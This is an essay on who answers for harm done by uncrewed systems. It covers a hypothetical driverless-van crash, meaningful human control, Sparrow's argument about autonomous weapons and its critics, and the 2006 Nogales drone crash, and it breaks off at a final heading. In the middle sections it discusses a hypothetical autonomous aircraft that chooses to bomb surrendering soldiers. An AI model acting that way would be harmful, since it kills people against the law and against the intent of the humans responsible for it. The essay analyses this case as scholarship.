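# Who answers when an uncrewed system acts: chains of responsibility and the organisation's duty to retain control

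## Responsibility, accountability and control when nobody is aboard

An uncrewed system is a vehicle, vessel, aircraft or weapon that operates with nobody aboard to control it. A person may steer it remotely, its software may steer it, or the two may take turns. Examples include some delivery vans, cargo ships, survey drones and missiles. The driver is the obvious first person to answer for harm done by a crewed vehicle, because the driver checked the vehicle, saw or should have seen the hazard, and could brake. When nobody is aboard, the operating organisation (the company, agency or armed force that runs the system day to day) has divided the driver's tasks among people in several places, some of whom finished their part years earlier.

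It is easy to name one of those people as responsible without establishing whether that person could have done anything about the harm.

### A van, some mud and a cyclist

A commentary for fleet managers on Mondaq, a publisher of legal news, imagines a driverless delivery van with mud over one of its sensors and asks who had to make sure that it was fit to set out. Suppose, to fill out the example with invented details, that the van belongs to a parcel company and drives itself around a city. On a wet morning a lorry leaving a building site throws mud over the sensor that covers the van's left side. The signal weakens, though not by enough to set off the "blocked sensor" alarm, and the van carries on. Eight minutes later it turns left across a cyclist and breaks her leg. Seven people or bodies had a hand in this:

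- The designer mounted the sensor low on the bodywork and fitted no washer.
- The software supplier set the alarm threshold high, so that vans would not stop for every splash of rain. Three weeks before the crash it sent out an update that lowered the threshold, with a note warning that the old setting could leave a van blind on one side.
- The maintainer cleaned the sensors the night before. He had the update ready but no permission to install it.
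- The dispatcher sent the van past the building site, although another van had come back from there caked in mud the previous day.
- The remote operator, who monitors, advises or steers vans from another place, was looking after twelve of them. A warning about this one appeared on her screen two seconds before the impact.
- An executive at the parcel company read the supplier's note and postponed all updates until after the Christmas rush.
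- The regulator approved the van for city streets after tests on clean roads.

Even with a driver in the seat, several parties may share control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving, counts government, regulators, manufacturers and the driver among them. The Mondaq commentary lists what investigators would want to know after a driverless crash, hardly any of which concerns the last two seconds before it: whether the vehicle was within its authorised conditions, whether anybody acted on safety-critical updates, who authorised the journey, what information the operator had, and what records prove any of it.

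### Responsibility, accountability, liability

*Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2024) distinguishes forward-looking from backward-looking responsibility. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see that something is done or avoided. For example, the maintainer had to clean the sensors, and the operator had to watch her vans. Backward-looking responsibility means being the proper person to blame. The operator fulfilled her duty to watch the van, so blame for the crash does not follow from that duty.

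Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Verdiesen classes it as a form of backward-looking responsibility, owed to a forum such as a court or a board of inquiry. It is distinct from blame. The parcel company is accountable to the regulator, which can demand its records and ground its vans, but the manager who appears on the company's behalf may have joined the week after the crash, in which case she would not be to blame for it.

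Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation or bear a penalty. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) write that strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal connection to the event, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Under strict liability, the parcel company would have to compensate the cyclist even if nobody had been careless. A prosecutor seeking a conviction would have to show what a particular person knew and could have done.

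So there are several correct answers to who is responsible for the crash. The operator had the duty to watch, the company has to explain itself and pay, and the executive who shelved the update looks most deserving of blame. Burton, Habli and colleagues likewise separate the problems that autonomous systems create for moral responsibility, legal liability and safety assurance, because doing so shows more precisely where the risk comes from.

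Organisations try to settle such questions in advance with a chain of responsibility, which is a documented series of people and bodies, from designer to operator, each answerable for a stated part of the system's conduct. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022), an engineering paper, condenses the legal position into a single design requirement that an enquiry must be able to trace responsibility for every decision and action to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation that uses or supplies the system. The parcel company could meet that requirement simply by writing "remote operator" beside every entry, so the paper's further requirements matter more. They include an interface that gives the human leader the information needed to accept responsibility.

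### What the remote operator does

How much the operator can answer for depends on what she does from her desk. One van might use three modes of operation in a morning. In remote driving, she watches video and steers the van with a wheel. In remote assistance, the van steers itself and she advises it, for instance by confirming that it may cross a white line to get round a parked lorry. In full autonomy, the van completes its trip without either kind of help, although people still choose the route and decide to send it out.

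*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) uses a single category, "remote control", for arrangements in which the system or a human drives and a human intervenes. The requirements it lists are a link from each car to a remote operator, a driving licence for that operator, two-way communication and monitoring information. The category is too broad for apportioning blame because remote driving and remote assistance can fail in different ways. If the video lags during remote driving, the operator steers late. During remote assistance, she may respond correctly to a request that showed a lorry but omitted a cyclist. Where the vehicle drives itself and may also handle its own emergencies, the classification places human control in the design, through software testing, a permit to operate and a data recorder.

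Even a fully autonomous system is designed to work only under certain conditions, such as place, weather and traffic, which engineers call its operational design domain. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual understanding that the automation drives inside that domain and a human driver is responsible outside it. With no driver aboard to take over at the boundary, the system needs a fallback state, a predefined condition, such as stopping, that it enters when it cannot continue normally. Road rules call a similar idea a minimal risk condition.

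A fallback state only helps if the system detects that it needs one. The muddy van never stopped because the loss of signal stayed just below the alarm threshold and so counted as normal. Stopping can also be the wrong thing to do, as when a van reaches its fallback state as designed but halts on a level crossing. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would widen the design domain to cover where a system ought to operate as well as where it can. For example, a van might be able to drive past a school gate at closing time, but parents might still have good reason to keep it away.

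### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Verdiesen notes that Article 36, a British campaigning organisation, usually gets the credit for making it central to that debate from 2013 onwards. The phrase caught on before anybody had worked out in detail what it required, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to supply a theory. They start by criticising a rival phrase, "human in the loop", because a person can be in the loop and yet have no influence over the part of the process that matters, or know so little that the job amounts to pressing a button when a light comes on. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds two further problems, short decision times and the biases that a display can induce.

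Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory that the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza devised for ordinary human action. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action when the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone overcome by a phobia fails the first requirement, and a brainwashed person fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the mechanism, which gives them two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

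Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Getting things right so far is not enough, because the system must also be such that it would have got them right had the facts been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that sorted wolves from huskies without a mistake and turned out to be detecting snow in the background; a husky in the snow would have come out as a wolf. For the van, tracking amounts to a pair of conditionals:

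- If a cyclist were alongside, the van would wait.
- If the road were clear, the van would turn.

Mud makes the first false but not the second. The van was therefore already outside meaningful human control during the eight minutes it drove without a visible error.

The definition leaves open whose reasons count, as long as they are human. For road vehicles, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose counting the traffic rules set by public authorities and some unwritten conventions, but not the quirks of individual drivers. The reasons do not have to be good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and gets the unlawful attack she wanted, has meaningful control over the weapon and is therefore culpable.

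Tracing requires at least one human involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and its possible effects. Other people must also be able to legitimately hold that human to account for those effects. The idea extends how we judge drunk drivers, who may be incapable when they crash but chose to drink knowing they would drive. The same person must meet both conditions. If programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders will answer for it, while the commanders accept that they will answer but overestimate the weapon, nobody satisfies tracing. The parcel company's executive satisfies it because the supplier had warned him and it was his job to act on the warning.

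Operators therefore have a duty to check beforehand whether the system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers should not make that check unduly difficult. An operator who starts her shift knowing that the alarm panel is not working cannot later excuse herself by saying that no alarm sounded.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* reports that the concept remains vague and contested in law. Verdiesen objects that engineers and soldiers normally understand control to include the ability to cause or prevent an outcome directly. Nobody has that ability once an autonomous weapon is in flight, and she prefers to speak of human oversight. Her objection applies especially to the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to guarantee that there are people able and motivated to prevent harm, but their definition requires only understanding. An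 engineer at the software supplier could fully understand the blind side and expect blame for it, yet have no way to stop a van.

### Information, time, authority and means

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues come closer to what is missing. They ask that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority to control the system, and that their authority should not exceed their ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

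Ability, in their sense, includes perceiving what is going on and having the tools and time to act. A driver lacks the tools in a car without a steering wheel, and lacks the time if the car alerts them only at the last second. The rule therefore yields a four-part test, under which a person can fairly answer for an outcome only if they had the information, time, authority and means to change it. The test applies to the van as follows.

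| Who | Information | Time | Authority | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Knew that roads get muddy | Years | Over the sensor and its position | Could have fitted a washer |
| Software supplier | Knew of the blind side | Three weeks | None over the company's vans | Could write the update and warn |
| Maintainer | Knew that an update was waiting | Three weeks | None over updates | Had the update ready |
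| Dispatcher | Knew of the mud, not of the blind side | Overnight | Over the route | Had another route |
| Remote operator | A warning, and no view of the left side | Two seconds | Could order a stop | A stop command, too slow to help |
| Executive | Had read the supplier's note | Three weeks | Over updates and staffing | Could order the update |
| Regulator | Saw tests on clean roads only | Months | Could refuse approval | Could demand more tests |

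The executive meets all four conditions. The designer does too, but for an earlier and vaguer choice. The regulator lacked information but could have asked for it. The test should therefore cover every earlier moment as well as the moment of impact, because a test of the moment of impact alone would clear drunk drivers of blame.

Jarmak (2026) gives a similar list for software review in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. She warns that a person reviewing code produced by software may see too little, come too late, have no practical way to check, or lack the authority to call a halt. For each role that an organisation calls accountable, she recommends picking a real action and testing whether the person in that role can reject, stop or reverse it. An inquiry could ask whether any of the same four problems affected a drone pilot, or a ship's master working from an office ashore.

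If the parcel company names the remote operator as responsible for the crash, it creates a capability gap, in which the person named lacks the information, time, authority or means to act. A responsibility gap is a harm for which blame seems due although no person fairly deserves it. The van case as told has no responsibility gap, because the executive can fairly be blamed. The case would be different if nobody had chosen the alarm threshold, the software had derived it from driving data, no reasonable test would have exposed the flaw, and all seven parties had done their jobs well. If the van still made a turn that people would call reckless in a human driver, and blame seemed due for that turn, there would be a responsibility gap. Naming the operator as responsible would not close it, and would also create a capability gap.

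An organisation can close a capability gap by assigning fewer vans to each operator, providing earlier warnings, or letting the maintainer ground a vehicle. Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility gaps exist, and the best-known argument that they do concerns a weapon that chooses its own targets.

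## An autonomous aircraft kills surrendering soldiers: the argument that nobody is responsible

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an uncrewed military aircraft, controlled by sophisticated software, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled their surrender. He stipulates that there was no malfunction, targeting error or confusion in the orders, and that the aircraft attacked with full knowledge of the situation. It also had reasons, though none that could justify the killing. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that the bombing would terrify other enemy troops. A human pilot who did the same would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom we should try when there is no pilot.

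Sparrow uses "reasons" to mean those an observer would read into the aircraft's behaviour, which might come from a weighted calculation rather than thoughts. Designers could well program a weapon to preserve friendly forces, damage enemy morale and collect data on new bombs, and some weightings of these objectives would favour bombing the column.

Sparrow's argument concerns future machines whose software learns from experience and forms something like its own beliefs and values. He excludes existing weapons such as cruise missiles, which find their own way to a target but in his view raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons.

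### The argument step by step

Sparrow concludes that it would be unethical to use such a weapon, because nobody could fairly answer for what it did. His argument has five premises:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon whose nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses to do.
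3. The commander who sent it into action is not responsible either.
4. The machine cannot be responsible.
5. There is nobody else to hold responsible.

Sparrow does not spell out the last premise, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

The premise about fighting comes from just war theory, the ethics of when and how people may wage war. Sparrow writes that if nobody will answer for killing an enemy, we treat that enemy like vermin. The dead soldiers' relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. A more practical reason is that courts cannot prosecute war crimes without defendants. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that make such deaths typical. He thinks this objection already applies to anti-personnel mines, because nobody decides whom they kill.

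Sparrow gives two reasons for not holding the programmers responsible. If they warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, anyone who deploys it anyway takes over the responsibility. More importantly, a weapon that learns can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

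Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a barrage accepts that some shells will land off target, and answers for the people they kill. Sparrow agrees that this works as long as "autonomous" means only "unpredictable". But when a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence the choice without determining it. The more autonomous the weapon is, the greater the risk of punishing her for a decision she did not control.

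As for the machine, Sparrow assumes that punishment has to make the offender suffer. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or scrap it, but none of these would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that moved us, so that we would owe it compensation if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person. There would then be no point in sending it to war in place of a human soldier, because its death would matter as much as the soldier's.

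Sparrow thinks future weapons will fall somewhere between tool and person, and he compares them to child soldiers. Children make real decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them. Yet children do not understand killing well enough to deserve punishment for it. An army could still stipulate that the commander always answers for what the weapon does. Sparrow sees no other solution, but he thinks this one only moves the unfairness from the weapon's victims to the officer.

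Requiring a person to approve every attack might avoid the problem. Sparrow grants that this would work for a time but doubts that it would last. Air combat may come to allow less time than a human needs to decide, and an enemy can jam the link to the person who approves. Approval is also a weaker safeguard when a fighter pilot relies on software to label aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot has the authority to fire but no independent information to check the label against, so there is a capability gap even with a person aboard.

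### Matthias and the machine that keeps learning

Andreas Matthias reached a similar result earlier, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), without supposing anything so close to a human mind. In his account, responsibility requires control, and the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, because everybody knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Nobody can write a reliable manual, however, for a machine that keeps changing its behaviour after delivery.

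Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was to cross, and uses those records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the rover chose its route using data it collected on Mars.

His other examples are more ordinary. The lifts in some office towers learn the building's traffic patterns by trial and error, a method known as reinforcement learning. They have to make mistakes to learn what works. An engineer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but in the meantime an executive may wait half an hour on the 34th floor and miss an important meeting.

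Matthias's argument depends only on unpredictability, so it covers any uncrewed system that learns while operating, including delivery vans. Sparrow would give up the weapon, but Matthias thinks that giving up learning machines is unrealistic and that morality and law will have to change.

An operating organisation can reduce a weapon's unpredictability. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) points out that it may be low if the weapon cannot learn during a mission, and that the likely harm also depends on how far the weapon travels, how much explosive it carries and whether civilians have left the area. But a weapon that has stopped learning can still make unexpected mistakes. The image classifier that treated snow as a sign of a wolf could have finished its training years earlier and still labelled the next husky in snow as a wolf.

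### The commander knew the risk

The weakest part of Sparrow's argument is his case for excluding the commander, as his own comparison with child soldiers shows. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, cite Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. Kony is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. The children had some autonomy, but that does not excuse the man who armed them. Similarly, anyone who lets a learner driver take the car out alone is negligent, even if the learner can nearly drive.

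Simpson and Müller accept that responsibility gaps occur. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger in Britain. If their parents could not reasonably have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But nobody had armed those boys and sent them out to fight, the way somebody arms and launches a military aircraft.

Miller makes the same point about politicians and commanders. If they deployed a weapon whose behaviour they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable and potentially disastrous, they are morally responsible for the unjust harm that results.

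Sparrow can reply that Kony wanted the killings, and a careless officer at least had warning of them, but an officer might launch the aircraft after years of excellent test results. She looks more like the parents in the Bulger case. Even if she was reckless, recklessness is a different wrong from deciding to kill prisoners, and nobody has answered for that decision. Sparrow concedes in a footnote that other people can share responsibility for what an autonomous agent does, but he insists that we cannot attribute the agent's actions to anyone else, because the agent is their author.

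The reply is only partly successful. It shows that a commander's guilt depends on what she knew and could have found out, as it does with any dangerous equipment, but not that a machine incapable of guilt can remove hers. Sparrow's argument requires the machine to be enough of an agent to remove the commander's responsibility, but not enough of one to be responsible itself. He cites child soldiers as evidence that such agents exist, but in their case the adults remain responsible. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, published in the same journal as Sparrow's article, also calls his argument flawed and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle.

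### Sharing responsibility, or accepting it in advance

Sparrow considers the candidates for responsibility one at a time. Miller thinks that designers, manufacturers and operators who knew of the danger would be jointly responsible with the authorities who chose to deploy the weapon, even though no single person did enough to deserve all the blame.

Sometimes the responsible party may be an institution, because a group can reach a decision that none of its members supports. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. Suppose a board of three will approve an aircraft only if it recognises surrender, its operators can recall it, and its crews on the ground have enough training. Each member doubts a different one of these:

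| | Recognises surrender? | Operators can recall it? | Crews have enough training? | Would approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each question and follows the majority each time, it approves an aircraft that all three members would have rejected. It seems right to hold the board responsible. But the members could foresee the result, and any of them could have objected, so they may also be responsible as individuals.

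An institution can apologise, pay compensation and change its procedures, but it cannot go to prison. Sparrow writes of holding individuals responsible, so an institution's guilt alone might not satisfy him. Sharing responsibility also carries a practical risk, because if twenty people each bear a small part of it, each may assume that somebody else is checking whether the aircraft recognises a white flag.

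Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He describes moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can take in new kinds of technology. It has adapted before, notably to companies. But our ability to extend the practice does not settle whether the person we blame deserves it, which is Sparrow's concern.

Somebody could also volunteer to be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that somebody must answer for everything done in a conflict. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do. A general who had agreed to this would have little reason to complain of unfairness if she were held responsible.

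The general's consent would settle who has to explain the killings and who has to resign, but it would not make her guilty. If a man offers to serve his brother's prison sentence, the brother still committed the crime. If the general knows nothing about the aircraft and cannot ground it, she has consented to a capability gap.

### A tolerable rate of failure

Even careful commanders will sometimes launch an aircraft that kills somebody it should have spared. Simpson and Müller deal with these cases by treating the weapon as a piece of engineering. A bridge has a tolerance level, meaning the degree of reliability it ought to have, given what it costs, what it is worth and who suffers if it fails. Suppose the bridge collapses:

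- If a seven-ton lorry crossed despite a five-ton limit, the driver is responsible.
- If the engineer used too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too.
- If the cause was a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, and a stronger bridge would have wasted money, nobody is.

For a weapon, public authorities would set the tolerance level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions that level was set for. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Even if everyone did their part, the weapon might still attack some non-combatants, one for every 100 combatants in Simpson and Müller's example. Nobody would be blameworthy for those deaths, and they accept this "blameworthiness gap". Someone might still owe compensation, as a drug company might to a patient who suffers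 a rare but known side effect.

They attach two conditions. Call the risk of unjust death that enemy civilians face from an all-human force r₁, and their risk from a force that includes robots r₂. Then r₂ must be lower than r₁, and it must also be as low as technology allows. It is not enough for a weapon to reduce the total number of deaths, as an example from the philosopher James Lenman shows. Each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so we expect 40 deaths. A government can choose between two policies:

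- **Policy E** cuts everybody's risk to 1 in a million. Expected deaths: 20,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 20.
- **Policy F** cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. Expected deaths: 19,000,000 × 1/19,000,000 + 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 + 10 = 11.

Policy F saves more lives, but a million people face five times their original risk for the benefit of everybody else. Robot weapons would be objectionable in the same way if they protected one side's soldiers by endangering the other side's civilians. But if r₂ is lower than r₁, the civilians are safer too, even if the soldiers who stay at home gain more.

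Matthias anticipated this kind of answer and rejected it, writing that even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their optimum, people have no guarantee about the one they are in, so the figure does not help with responsibility. He is right about the statistic by itself. But someone also decides what level to tolerate, and we can ask who set the figure, who tested the weapon against it, and who knew the results.

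Testing is the harder part in Sparrow's example of surrendering soldiers. Simpson and Müller state their conditions in terms of non-combatants, but a weapon could be safer for civilians than a human pilot and still be worse at recognising surrender. Its failure rate for surrender would therefore have to be measured separately. To be 95 per cent confident that an aircraft attacks surrendering troops in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, testers need about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure, all similar to those it will meet in war.

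Simpson and Müller also suggest that their blameworthiness gap arises only for machines whose goals the programmers have fixed. Sparrow's aircraft may be more autonomous than that, and for such machines Simpson and Müller rely instead on the argument about Kony.

### Does somebody have to answer for every death?

Simpson and Müller also reject Sparrow's premise that somebody must be responsible for every death. They think the crucial question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. Sparrow would object that this leaves out the respect we owe an enemy. Simpson and Müller reply that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, and that people who have grown used to killing by artillery will probably get used to killing by robots. The claim about robots is a prediction, and even if it proves true, getting used to a way of killing does not make it respectful.

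Sparrow later developed the appeal to respect into a separate argument against autonomous weapons. *Robots and Respect* (2016) responds that the supposed difference between these weapons and widely accepted ones is illusory. Soldiers who fire a shell from 20 kilometres away also show little personal regard for the people it kills.

John Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist and thinks some of them are welcome. In a tragic choice, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator, whoever decides fails somebody and has to live with it. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare people that burden, provided we do not then look for a person to blame. Even if the argument holds for hospitals, it does not apply to Sparrow's case, because bombing people who have surrendered is simply wrong and involves no tragic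 choice.

### What a commander would sign before take-off

Several of these replies depend on what the commander knew before the launch. Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes a procedure for making sure the commander knew enough. Devitt borrows it from medicine, where patients can write an advance care directive while they are still able to decide which treatments they would refuse later. In an "advance control directive", a commander would authorise beforehand what a weapon may do when nobody can supervise it, because it acts too fast, acts too slowly to hold anyone's attention, or is one of too many to watch.

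The commander would start by learning how the system behaves in simulators, which would slow fast systems down and speed slow ones up so that she could follow their decisions at a human pace. She would need to know how the system makes decisions, what makes it halt, and what its reports mean. For example, a sensor may report 95 per cent confidence that an object is an enemy truck. That figure describes how well the image fits the software's model, and an enemy might still fool the software with cardboard wheels.

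She then decides, with lawyers, engineers and people with operational experience, what the system may and may not do, including when it may fail to act. For example, an uncrewed vessel on a secret mission might pass a boat in distress, and somebody has to decide beforehand whether it should reveal its position to help.

Devitt lists nine suggested contents and leaves the details to each state. With invented entries for Sparrow's aircraft, a directive might look like this:

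| Contents | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Description of the system | Range, sensors and known weaknesses, including poor vision in smoke |
| Operating conditions | Daylight and clear air, over one marked valley |
| Authorised missions | Attack moving armoured vehicles, never people on foot |
| Legal and governance rules | The law protecting those who surrender, and the national rules on using force |
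| Commander's goals and tolerance of risk | Let ten vehicles escape rather than hit one that may be surrendering |
| Lines of responsibility | Manufacturer for the recognition software, commander for the mission |
| Safety procedures | If in doubt, hold fire and return |
| Recovery of a damaged aircraft | Disarm it before anyone approaches |
| Records | Images and sensor readings from before and after each attack |

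The commander who prepares the directive signs it. Devitt suggests that, as a general rule, the commander's superior must also understand it and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment. The aircraft would keep its records for the later review.

Suppose an aircraft with this directive bombs the column. If tests had shown it mistaking surrendering crews for fighting ones and the commander signed anyway, she bears much of the blame. If the manufacturer hid those tests, the blame shifts to the manufacturer, because a commander given only part of the information has not decided freely. If nobody had thought to test for surrender, the planning team has to explain why.

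Defining surrender in software would be difficult. Miller argues that software cannot recognise moral properties such as innocence, so programmers have to substitute something a sensor can detect. His example is a rule to shoot only at weapon-carrying bipeds in light blue uniforms with no other bipeds close by. That rule would permit shooting a lone soldier in that uniform who surrenders by walking forward with his rifle held over his head.

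The medical precedent is also discouraging. Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways nobody planned for. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt answers that machines, unlike patients, cannot change their minds or depart from what the commander authorised. That may be true of a limited system, but Sparrow's aircraft is by definition not determined by its orders. No commander could honestly sign a directive for it, and she would need the authority to refuse.

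### If only some of the premises hold

If all five premises hold, armed forces must not use weapons that are autonomous in Sparrow's strong sense. They may still use cruise missiles, and weapons that act only with a person's approval, provided that person can judge what they are approving.

The premise about the commander is probably false. If so, the argument doesn't support banning these weapons outright, but it does require that before one is launched, somebody with the power to refuse the launch has learned enough about the weapon to answer for the result. Nobody can meet this condition for an aircraft whose behaviour is unpredictable, so launching one would be reckless. Much of Sparrow's ban is therefore still justified, but because the commander would be guilty rather than because nobody would be responsible.

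If Sparrow is right that nobody would be responsible for these deaths, but wrong that somebody must always be answerable, the lack of anyone to hold responsible would count seriously against the weapon but would have to be weighed against the lives it might save. Finding someone responsible would not by itself make a weapon acceptable either. Miller thinks there is arguably no moral responsibility gap, yet would still prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop, because only humans can understand moral principles and act on them.

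Matthias's argument does not depend on the rules of war, so it is unaffected if Sparrow's premise about them is false. Its conclusion is also easier to accept, because societies already use insurance and taxes to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. The cyclist hit by the parcel company's van could be compensated in that way, though she would still not know whether anybody should have prevented the crash.

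## The border drone that crashed near Nogales in 2006, and the move from pilot to company

On 25 April 2006, shortly before four in the morning, an uncrewed Predator B aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan glided into a rocky hillside near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. US Customs and Border Protection used the aircraft to watch the Mexican border. Under contract, its manufacturer, General Atomics, maintained the aircraft and flew it from a ground control station at an army airfield in Sierra Vista. It was the first uncrewed-aircraft accident that the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent federal agency for transport accidents, had investigated (NTSB, 2007).

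A pilot on the ground controlled the Predator B, and he made a mistake. Unlike the machines Sparrow and Matthias imagined, the aircraft made no choices of its own that could make it unclear who was to blame. But the agency had let the pilot fly before he had finished his training, and on consoles that often froze.

### Two consoles and one lever

The control station had two almost identical consoles. The pilot flew the aircraft from the first, and a Border Patrol agent worked its camera from the second. If the first console failed, the pilot could transfer control to the second. Each console had a "condition lever" whose function depended on what the console was doing at the time, as the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) explains:

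| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve, so the engine can run | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle. This was harmless until the second console took over flying, when a lever in that position would stop the engine. The checklist therefore required the pilot to match the levers before switching consoles and to have a pilot in each seat.

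The consoles gave trouble before take-off. The flight should have left at 17:00 on 24 April, but the first console could not establish a link with the aircraft. Support staff at the manufacturer's facility in California had not seen the problem before, and suggested swapping the main processor cards between the two consoles. Both then worked, and the aircraft took off at 18:51. At 3:00 the next morning the accident pilot began his second turn at the controls:

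1. Soon after he took over, the lower screen of the first console went blank. When the picture came back, the flight data on it had frozen.
2. He told the Border Patrol agent that he needed the second console, and the agent left the station. At some point he also rang his former instructor, who was in a hangar across the tarmac.
3. At 3:32:57 he transferred control without using the checklist. The lever on the second console was in the middle, so the fuel valve closed.
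4. At 3:33:01 an engine warning appeared on one of the console's lower displays.
5. He noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. According to the technician in the station, he said that the second console had frozen too.
6. He and the technician decided to switch off the ground transmitter, so that the aircraft would start the automatic procedure for a lost link. By 3:35:03 the station was receiving no data at all.

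Before the transfer, the pilot checked the first two items on the checklist, the stability system and the ignition, but not the third, the lever.

The pilot could still have saved the aircraft. The engine could restart in the air once the lever was forward, and the second console had not frozen. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. He had about two minutes, but the console made the diagnosis hard. The display in front of him was set up for a camera operator and showed no engine data. The lower display mixed the engine warning with several others in no order of urgency. The alarm used the same tone for every fault, and the technician who heard it thought they had lost the satellite link. The pilot had the authority, the means and just enough time to restart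 the engine, but he did not have the information in a form he could use.

Any handover between consoles carries this risk if the new console's settings can differ from what the aircraft is doing. There are broadly three defences. The pilot can match the settings by hand, the software can block the transfer until they match, or the new console can adopt the aircraft's current settings and ignore its levers until somebody moves them. At Nogales the only defence was for the pilot to match the settings by hand, and the pilot, in a hurry, didn't do it. Ships face a similar problem when command passes from one control centre to another.

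### A fallback that needed an engine

In its fallback state, the lost-link procedure, the aircraft was supposed to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course until somebody restored the link. Without an engine, it could only glide. To save its battery, it also shut down several systems, including the satellite link, which was the backup means of control, and the transponder, which reports an aircraft's position and altitude to air traffic controllers. The automatic ignition depended on the satellite equipment, so the engine could not restart automatically. The aircraft then sank below the ground station's line of sight, and the crew could no longer reach it by radio.

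The instructor came in shortly after the technician switched off the transmitter. He looked at the second console and said the controls were in the wrong position. He tried to regain contact from that station and from a mobile one nearby, but the aircraft was already too low.

The fallback had weaknesses that would have mattered even with the engine running. It did not include a landing, so if nobody restored the link, the aircraft would circle until its fuel ran out and crash somewhere along the route. A second contractor had chosen the route using a satellite-image website, where some pictures were one to three years old, and the agency checked it on the same website. Neither used any other method to make sure the route avoided people's homes.

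Air traffic controllers did not know the route either. The agency had changed it without telling them, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) letter to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator. The aircraft had previously flown itself home after losing its link, so the controllers' supervisor expected a call about 45 minutes later to say that it had landed. When no call came, he did not know what to do. Neither the pilot nor the controllers declared an emergency, and for nearly three hours the controllers responsible for that airspace did not know where the aircraft was. Their manager later explained that he had not filed an accident report because nobody had boarded the aircraft, and the official definition of an accident did require somebody to have boarded.

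### What the pilot did wrong, and what the agency did

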